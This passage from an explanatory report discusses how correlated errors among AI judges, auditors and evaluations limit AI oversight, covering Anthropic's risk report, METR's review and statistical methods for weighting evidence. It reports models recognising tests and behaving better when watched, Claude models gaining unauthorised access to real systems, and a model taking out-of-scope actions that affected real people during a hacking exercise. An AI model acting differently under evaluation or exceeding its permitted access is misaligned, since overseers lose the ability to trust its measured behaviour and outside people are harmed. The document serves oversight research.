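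Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that similar mistakes also distort grading. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for each model's real accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

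These studies measure how similar the wrong answers are. The chance that two auditors both miss a flaw depends on the correlation between their errors and on how often each errs. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured both for 15 models that judged whether claims were true. In some tests they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

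With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of joint mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This may be because a model from another family makes more mistakes, even if they are different ones.

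Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without an answer key by giving the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. This check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a shared error when at least one of the models is consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

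### Panels of AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. In three other tests, including one where the judges chose the better of two AI answers, the equivalent number was between 2.0 and 2.5.

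The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. In the other three tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies.

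Kohli also tried minimum-variance weights, calculated from the correlations between the judges' errors. In one test, they closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, but in another they did worse than a plain majority vote. These estimated weights are unstable for the same reason as in economic forecasting.

Groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three sentence tests. But the comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them make is counted as the "correct" answer.

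### Grading an auditor's independence

A protocol from September 2026 would require auditors to report how independent they are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
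| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, prompts and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party with enforceable access | No AI components | Records from secure hardware that proves which code produced them |

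The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even a regulator-appointed auditor would get 0 if it used the same model as the audited system and relied on that system's account of events.

Ghanem and Al-Bander justify the scale for shared components with the formula for the effective number of sources. They conclude that, at a correlation of 0.5, auditors built on the same model never count for more than two independent auditors, however many there are. The 0.5 is illustrative, not measured.

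This limit applies to averages. An audit can succeed if just one reviewer finds the flaw, so the chance that every reviewer misses it matters more. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that chance with the beta factor, which engineers use for backup systems that can all fail from one cause. In this model, a fault defeats every reviewer at once with probability γ. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. A single reviewer's miss rate is then

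p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The beta factor, β = γ/p, is the share of misses with a common cause. The probability that all k reviewers miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second part toward zero but leaves γ unchanged.

Ghanem and Al-Bander take a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, which they infer from Kohli's panel. This gives γ = 4.6% and β = 0.46. IEC 61508, an engineering safety standard, gives β values of only about 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse electronic systems.

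However, a correlation between pairs of reviewers does not prove that there are faults no reviewer can find. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for software, that some inputs are harder than others, can produce the same correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two explanations and credit the point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. The table shows the chance that every reviewer misses a fault.

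| Reviewers | Independent misses | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | almost 0 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Kohli's main test can help decide between them. The next table shows how often all nine judges would be predicted to be right or wrong together, based only on their average error rate, 32.5%, and average correlation, 0.391. The predictions for varying difficulty use a beta distribution for how the chance of an error varies across items, as Ghanem and Al-Bander do.

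| | All nine judges right | All nine judges wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 29.0% | 5.1% |
| Prediction: independent errors | 2.9% | 0.004% |
| Prediction: common cause | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Prediction: varying difficulty | 28.8% | 4.7% |

Varying difficulty fits far better than the common-cause model. All nine judges were wrong on only 5.1% of the items, so β was at most about 0.16 in this test, whereas the common-cause model implies 0.49. If difficulty varies, adding reviewers would keep helping, but slowly. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, it would take 14 such reviewers to match two independent ones. Judging sentences differs from auditing, though, and a common cause may matter more when, for example, one attack fools every model in a family.

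Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody has measured the beta factor (β) for AI auditors, and that applying results from judges to auditors is only a hypothesis. They use a model to estimate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report 5.9% of certain faults that the first agent missed. They assume a β of 0.90 and a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

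The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find for themselves. Data on pairs of auditors cannot separate the two explanations, so Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in AI agents and measuring how often groups of three or more auditors all miss them.

### Mixed human and AI review

People and AI models may have different weaknesses. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI reviewer can be valuable because it doesn't get tired or grow used to bad practice. Radpour criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered AI models unsafe to use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI model catches 70%, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards get past both, provided their misses are independent.

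Radpour says the benefit depends on errors not being strongly correlated, but the paper's calculations all assume independence. The joint miss rate would be 11.5% with a correlation of 0.3 and 15.2% with a correlation of 0.5. At about 0.76, it would reach 20%, and the AI model would add nothing. Radpour gives no measurement of the correlation but cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

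Shenoy and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people and AI models find different flaws. The human auditors together fully identified 14 of the 33 planted flaws, and adding the reports of nine AI auditors raised the total to 20. People found one flaw that every AI auditor missed. These totals assume that someone could pick out the correct findings from all the reports, which also contained many wrong ones.

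False alarms make this harder because they can overwhelm reviewers when real problems are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of their auditors' warnings would be correct. Radpour, however, treats false alarms as a minor problem compared with a missed hazard.

The correlation also depends on how people and AI models work together. Radpour warns that the most dangerous errors occur when people accept an AI model's wrong answer without checking it. A person who reads the AI report first may overlook whatever it leaves out. Reviewers could reduce this risk by recording their own findings before reading the AI report.

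## A developer's risk report and METR's review of it

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on catastrophic risks from its AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment two months later. Both judged the risk low, but for different reasons, and neither used a formula to combine the evidence. Much of Anthropic's case depends on one assumption.

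### How Anthropic combined its evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In the misalignment section, Anthropic considers whether such a model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The expected harm from each kind is

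probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Anthropic grades these factors in words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (graded together with harm) | – | Low |

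Most of these grades depend on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic needs this claim because much of its evidence is that nobody has seen a serious problem. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

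Anthropic bases the "very low" in the second row on four lines of evidence. It saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic also argues that the training it used was somewhat unlikely to produce such misalignment, and its alignment assessment of the new models did not find any. Considering each line separately, Anthropic describes unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, but as "very unlikely" on all four together.

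That last step is sound only if the four lines do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose an aligned model always passes each check and a misaligned one passes a quarter of the time. Four independent checks would then cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 4⁴ = 256. But if 10% of misaligned models had covert capabilities that got them through every check, a misaligned model would pass all four with probability

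0.1 + 0.9/256 ≈ 0.10

The odds would then fall by a factor of only about 10, and more checks of the same kind could not improve on that.

Claim 1 also affects the multiplication. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat low" in the second row. He reasons that if pervasive misalignment is still unknown, it must have escaped detection, so Anthropic has probably not prevented the harm. The invented numbers below illustrate the size of the problem.

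| | Claim 1 true (90% likely) | Claim 1 false (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| Product | 0.2% | 18% | 1.98% |

The correct figure is 1.98%, about two and a half times the 0.78% that comes from multiplying the two averages. The two factors covary positively because both are worse when Claim 1 is false.

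According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims together implied a "very low" risk from the pathways it considered, but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the site ai.rud.is.

This resembles adding a prediction variance, which reduces a source's weight in a weighted average. But when a risk is close to zero, extra uncertainty raises the estimate itself, because the true risk could be far above the best guess but not far below it. For example, a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5% give an average of 0.59%.

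### METR's judgement

METR's review is by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

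That last doubt greatly reduces the value of Anthropic's own rating. Suppose Anthropic's methods rated 95% of low-risk models "low", but also 80% of high-risk ones. A "low" rating would then raise the odds that a model is low-risk by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is a quarter of a bit by Kaur's measure.

METR therefore discounted the evidence behind two of Anthropic's three factors, alignment training (supposed to make misalignment improbable) and safeguards (supposed to limit the harm). The reviewers' specific reason for discounting the safeguards evidence was that examples in the internal version of the report, missing from the public version, led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

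The evidence about capabilities depends less on Anthropic. In a March 2026 review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But a model that hides its abilities could distort such estimates too. Arguments that rely on limited capabilities also go out of date quickly. In September, METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

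METR has previously assessed an argument separately from its conclusion. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Recording only whether METR agreed with each rating would miss this kind of criticism.

### What the public could not see

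Withheld evidence can bias a public report in the same way that unpublished trials probably biased the case for magnesium. Anthropic's section on automated research is a second example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the section's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

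In both examples the private version was less reassuring. Two examples do not establish a pattern, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for withholding the material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

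For that assessment, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such a disclosure is a reason for readers to be less certain, but they can't work out from it how far to move their estimate, or sometimes in which direction, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

### Errors in the developer's data

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the misalignment section solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. A reviewer who sees only the report can find bad reasoning but will usually miss a mistake in the underlying data.

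If both parties estimated the same risk θ from the same data, their estimates would be

developer's estimate = θ + d + e₁

reviewer's estimate = θ + d + e₂

Here d is the error in the data, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors each party makes in interpreting it. Suppose d has a variance of 3 and e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1. Each estimate then has a variance of 4. The average of the two has a variance of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, but treating the estimates as independent would give 2. The difference between the estimates is e₁ − e₂, so d cancels out and the two parties could agree perfectly even if the data were badly wrong.

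Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how such an error can arise. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. A reviewer given only the original set would have counted three incidents, however carefully they read it.

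Preparing data for an outside reviewer helped to expose the error. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The larger search makes another sampling gap less likely, but it relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by other models. AI judges tend to be lenient toward models that make mistakes similar to their own.

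The risk report also includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. The review would probably score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for components shared with the audited system. It was still of some use because, according to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training may have taught models to do well on the alignment assessment itself.

More access can make a reviewer less dependent on the data a developer chooses to share. A Japanese news article by Akinai (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The METR team can now look for records that Anthropic did not think to include, but any incident that Anthropic's systems never recorded would still be missing from both teams' data.

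### When a model recognises a test

The largest potential source of shared error is that models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and says that such recognition, which it calls evaluation awareness, may be more common than it believes.

A model that recognises a test sometimes writes that it is probably being tested, but otherwise the recognition appears only in its internal activity. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading that activity examined transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice the audited model made.

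By this measure, recognition influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) collects these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises the system card for confusing wording and incomplete results. The card also contains little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

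If models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, this lowers benchmark failure rates, red-team success rates and the number of problems found in behavioural audits. Positive weights cannot correct a bias that all the results share, and close agreement between the tests would not rule out such a bias.

#### How large is the effect?

A simple calculation suggests that the effect could be modest. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a proportion a of them. If recognition is equally likely in every scenario, then

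measured rate = real rate × (1 − a)

With a = 0.43, the real rate is 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75, times the measured rate. An error of this size would matter, but many other errors in safety evaluations are larger. For example, the typical error factor for OpenAI's simulated deployment was 2.4.

But the model probably recognises some scenarios more often than others, and those in which it could do great harm may also look the most artificial. If it recognised 95% of the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the real rate of misbehaviour would be 20 times the measured one, even if its average recognition rate were still 43%. The average over all transcripts is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Mowshowitz makes the related argument that recognition undermines an alignment assessment much more if the model is dangerous.

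Models sometimes misbehave in tests, so recognising a test does not prevent all misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points if the runs were independent. It is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where few people set such tasks and the general release models have safeguards.

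Newer models behaved better, but nobody has established why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the models were better trained or recognized that they were being tested. Repeating the exercise more often would measure the improvement more precisely, but it would not settle the disagreement.

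Recognizing a test might even make a model behave worse in some cases. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup connected it to the real internet. A model that believes nothing is real may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. This explanation is easy to overuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that mentions a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

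#### Measuring and avoiding the bias

The most direct way to measure the effect is to run the same scenarios with and without an intervention that weakens the model's internal recognition that it is being tested, and compare the rates of misbehaviour. Evaluators would also need a control intervention of similar strength, because disturbing a model's internal activity can change its behaviour for other reasons.

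Evaluators could also compare tests that differ in realism. Suppose a model recognises 43% of the scenarios in one test and 20% in another, and misbehaves in 2% and 3% of them. If misbehaviour falls in a straight line as recognition rises, the rate with no recognition is

(0.43 × 3% − 0.20 × 2%) / (0.43 − 0.20) ≈ 3.9%

This is equivalent to giving the more realistic test a weight of about 1.87 and the other about −0.87. As with the two kitchen scales, the negative weight removes a shared error. It would be justified only if realism were the sole difference between the two tests, which would be hard to arrange.

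Records of real use are less prone to this bias because the model usually has no test to recognise, but they include only what the developer's monitoring catches, and METR had doubts about that monitoring. Evidence from a model's internal activity is also less prone to it than evidence from the model's answers, since it may show that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. This evidence still depends on the tools used to read the activity and the judge that interprets it.

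### Would numerical weights have helped?

Inverse-total-variance weighting would probably not have improved METR's judgement. Anthropic's lines of evidence do not estimate the same quantity. One concerns earlier models, another the effects of training, and a third behaviour in tests. None comes with a variance for the risk of catastrophe, and there have been no catastrophes from which to calculate one.

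Even with invented variances, the choice of weights would hardly matter if the main error were shared. Suppose four lines of evidence each have an independent error with variance 1, and all share an error with variance 4. Weighting them equally gives a variance of 4 + 1/4 = 4.25, while relying on one line alone gives 5. Any other set of positive weights gives a variance between these two, so the choice of weights could reduce the standard deviation only from about 2.24 to 2.06.

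Better evidence would help more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators.

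Numbers could still make the reasons for a judgement clearer if assessors multiplied them instead of averaging them. The table uses invented figures to compare an assessor who trusts alignment training and safeguards with one who doesn't.

| Assessor and model | Chance that the model is capable of the harm | Chance that it would attempt it | Chance that safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
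| Trusting, current model | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Sceptical, current model | 2% | 25% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Trusting, more capable model | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Sceptical, more capable model | 50% | 25% | 40% | 5% |

If "low" means below 1%, the two assessors agree about the current model and disagree about the more capable one. The same may be true of Anthropic and METR. An average of their two "low" ratings would not show that METR's rating depends mainly on the first column, which is the most likely to change with the next model.

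## One benchmark, one red-team report and one audit: the full calculation

This example combines a benchmark score, a red-team report and an audit of one model, each already converted into an estimate of the same quantity, the rate of a particular harm in deployment. The inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real model.

### The three results

Each estimate is the log-odds that the harm occurs in a deployed conversation. This scale suits rare harms because a mistake in converting a test result into a deployment rate is more likely to double or halve the rate than to add a fixed amount to it. An error of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

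| Source | Estimated log-odds | Harms per 100,000 conversations | Own variance | Shared variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −9 | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Red-team report | −7 | 91 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Audit | −8 | 34 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each source's own variance is its identification variance plus any part of its prediction variance that affects only that source, such as error from odd phrasing in the benchmark's prompts. The rest of the prediction variance is shared, which might happen because the model recognises all three evaluations as tests or because the evaluators all overlooked the same type of request. The variances do not depend on the estimates, so a source gets no extra weight just because its estimate of harm is lower.

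Each estimate is then

xᵢ = θ + c + eᵢ

Here θ is the true log-odds, c is the shared error with variance s² = 1, and eᵢ is source i's own error with variance vᵢ. If all these errors are independent, the covariance between any two estimates is s². The correlation is 0.63 between the benchmark and each of the other sources, and 0.5 between the red-team report and the audit.

### The best weights and the variance floor

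The minimum-variance weights come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which here is

Σ = D + s²11ᵀ

D has the own variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 1 is a column of ones. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after someone adds a column multiplied by a row:

Σ⁻¹ = D⁻¹ − s²D⁻¹11ᵀD⁻¹ / (1 + s²P)

where P = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + 1/v₃. Multiplying by the column of ones gives the relative weights:

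Σ⁻¹1 = D⁻¹1 − D⁻¹1 × s²P / (1 + s²P) = D⁻¹1 / (1 + s²P)

The entries of D⁻¹1 are 1/vᵢ. The divisor is the same for every source, so it disappears when the weights are scaled to add up to one:

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / P

variance = 1/P + s²

The best weights therefore depend only on the own variances. Any average whose weights add up to one contains the whole of c, so the weights can reduce only the other errors. The variance of the result cannot be lower than the shared variance s².

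Lista describes the same procedure for two measurements, as do Valassi and Chierici: subtract the common variance (the covariance) from each measurement's variance, weight by the inverse of what remains, and add the common variance back at the end. This works only while the covariance is smaller than both variances, because otherwise one of the remaining variances would be negative.

In this example, the values of 1/vᵢ are 4, 1 and 1, so P is 6 and the variance is 1/6 + 1 ≈ 1.17. The next table compares these weights with those of the total-variance rule, which treats the three evaluations' total errors as if they were independent.

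| | Total-variance rule | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the benchmark | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Weight on the red-team report | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Weight on the audit | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Combined log-odds | −8.17 | −8.50 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 28 | 20 |
| Stated variance | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| True variance | 1.20 | 1.17 |

The rule's weights increase the true variance by only about 3%. The bigger problem is the stated variance, which is less than half the true variance. If the errors are normally distributed, the rule's 95% interval contains the true value only about 82% of the time. An evaluator could keep the simple weights and fix most of the problem by calculating the variance from the full covariance matrix.

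Even with the best weights, adding the red-team report and the audit lowers the variance only about 7% below the benchmark's 1.25. The table shows what happens when the developer commissions more red teams, each with its own error of variance 1 plus the same shared error.

| Extra red teams | Variance stated by the total-variance rule | True variance of that average | Variance with the best weights |
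|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The true variance approaches 1 while the stated variance approaches 0. Kohli found a similar levelling off with real AI judges. Five judges were worth 1.96 independent judges on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22.

Kaur describes a floor of this kind in terms of information. Suppose a model settles on one way of behaving whenever it infers that it is being tested. Every test then measures that behaviour, and provides information about the model's real safety only to the extent that the behaviour depends on it. No combination of tests can provide more information about the model's safety than this behaviour does, however much each test could have provided by itself.

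### Why the data cannot reveal the shared error

The three estimates differ by up to two units, but the shared error cancels out of every difference between them, as in the example of a developer and its reviewer. The differences therefore can't show how large that error is. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) notes that the data provide no estimate of the size of errors common to several measurements, and that the usual test of agreement can't detect them.

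For these three estimates, the test's total, calculated like Q for the magnesium trials but with the own variances, is

0.5² / 0.25 + 1.5² / 1 + 0.5² / 1 = 3.5

Three sources with these individual variances would disagree at least this much about 17% of the time, so the disagreement is unremarkable. That percentage would be the same if the shared variance were 0 or 100, so the value of 1 has to come from other evidence, such as a comparison of past test results with harm rates measured after release.

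### An audit with less of the shared error

Now suppose the audit is only one-fifth as exposed to the shared error, perhaps because the auditors worked from deployment records instead of tests. The model becomes

xᵢ = θ + λᵢc + eᵢ

where the exposure λᵢ is 1 for the benchmark and the red-team report and 0.2 for the audit. The audit's total variance falls from 2 to 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. The Sherman–Morrison formula now gives relative weights of

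(1 − kλᵢ) / vᵢ

k = s² × (sum of λᵢ/vᵢ) / (1 + s² × (sum of λᵢ²/vᵢ))

Here k = 5.2/6.04 ≈ 0.86, so the relative weights are 0.56, 0.14 and 0.83. A source with an exposure above 1/k would get a negative weight.

| | Total-variance rule | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the benchmark | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Weight on the red-team report | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Weight on the audit | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Combined log-odds | −8.13 | −8.27 |
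| Stated variance | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| True variance | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The audit's best weight rises from 0.17 to 0.54, although the variance of its own error is unchanged and is four times the benchmark's. The total-variance rule also gives the audit more weight, but not enough, because it accounts for the fall in the audit's variance but not the fall in its covariance with the other sources. The rule still understates the variance of the combined estimate, giving 0.44 instead of 0.70.

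The combined variance is now below the old floor of 1, which changes the value of further evidence. If the benchmark's own variance is all sampling noise, ten times as many items would lower the combined variance from 0.66 to 0.62. A second audit like the first, with an independent error, would lower it to 0.45.

Weights of 1.25 on the audit and −0.25 on the benchmark would cancel the shared error, because 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. But they would magnify the audit's own error, giving a variance of 1.58. The best weights avoid this by leaving some of the shared error in the result.

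All these gains depend on the figure of one-fifth. If the audit is in fact as exposed as the other sources, the average weighted by 0.37, 0.09 and 0.54 has a true variance of 1.34, about twice the stated 0.66. An evaluator who relies heavily on an audit for its independence therefore needs evidence of what the auditors used, who supplied it and which AI models helped them.

### A bias common to all three

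A shared error with a variance is one whose direction nobody knows. Now suppose that, in addition, every source is one unit too low. The weighted average becomes

w₁(x₁ − 1) + w₂(x₂ − 1) + w₃(x₃ − 1) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − 1

because the weights add up to one. The bias passes straight through whatever the weights are, including negative ones. With equal exposures and the best weights, the mean squared error rises from 1.17 to 1.17 + 1² = 2.17, but the calculated variance stays at 1.17.

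Weights that do not add up to one would not be a solution, because they would pull the estimate toward an arbitrary value and evaluators would need to know θ to choose them correctly. If evaluators know the bias, they should subtract it from the result. In this example, subtracting it would move the combined log-odds from −8.5 to −7.5, and the harm rate from 20 to 55 per 100,000 conversations.

Weights can help when there is some reason to think that one source is more biased than another. In the study of social distancing in Ghana, Lau added the assumption that two of the six outcomes were poorer measures and more biased than the others. Moving enough weight away from those two made the effect significant at the 5% level. Readers can then judge whether an assumption that strong is reasonable. An evaluator could make the same kind of assumption about an audit and a benchmark without claiming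 to know either bias exactly.

### Reporting a range

Nobody knows the shared variance exactly, so it is better to report how the answer changes with it. In the next table, exposures are equal again and the total variances stay at 1.25, 2 and 2, but the shared part of each variance changes from row to row. Each row uses the best weights for that case.

| Shared variance | Correlation between the benchmark and each other source | Combined harms per 100,000 | Standard deviation of the log-odds | 95% interval, harms per 100,000 |
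|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 0.75 | 7 to 122 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 26 | 0.94 | 4 to 163 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 24 | 1.01 | 3 to 175 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 20 | 1.08 | 2 to 169 |
| 1.25 | 0.79 | 12 | 1.12 | 1 to 110 |

The combined rate falls as the shared variance rises, because more weight goes to the benchmark, which has the lowest estimate. When the shared variance reaches 1.25, all of the benchmark's error is shared, and it gets all of the weight. A fair summary is that the best estimate is between 12 and 28 harms per 100,000 conversations, and that rates from about 1 to 180 are plausible.

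Suppose the developer has promised a rate below 150 per 100,000. The upper limit of the interval is below 150 in the first and last rows but above it in the three rows between them. An evaluator who tried only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that the correlation doesn't matter.

Sometimes evaluators know each source's total variance but have no model of what the sources share. Economists have the same problem when they combine statistics from different studies. Cocci and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Standard Errors for Calibrated Parameters*, show that the largest possible standard deviation of a weighted average is the sum of the sources' standard deviations, each multiplied by the size of its weight. For the total-variance weights of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, this is

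0.44 × 1.12 + 0.28 × 1.41 + 0.28 × 1.41 ≈ 1.28

With n sources, the worst case is at most √n times the figure for independent errors. Here that figure is 0.75, and the worst case is about 1.7 times as large.

*Bounds for Standard Errors in Combined Data* (Cha, Sasaki and Tan, 2026) also gives the smallest possible combined standard error. It is zero if the largest term in the sum is no bigger than the others put together, because the errors could then cancel completely. Here it is zero, because 0.50 is less than 0.39 + 0.39. But complete cancellation needs negative correlations, and a flaw that pushes every source in the same direction would not produce them. Ruling out negative correlations raises the lower limit to 0.75.

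Measured correlations can narrow the range further. Pairs of judges in Kohli's main test had error correlations between 0.16 and 0.60, which would put the standard deviation between 0.85 and 1.10. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges, depending on the dataset. Using 0.71 as the upper limit for the correlation would raise the top of the range to 1.15. These figures are only a starting point, because they describe AI judges marking the same items rather than a benchmark, a red team and an audit.

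Cha and colleagues suggest using the two limits to decide what to do next. If the limits are far apart, it may be worth collecting data on the correlations. If even the lower limit is too large for the decision, learning more about the correlations will not help, and the evaluator needs better sources.

### Dropping one source

Another check is to leave out each source in turn and recalculate the best weights. The next table shows the results for both versions of the audit.

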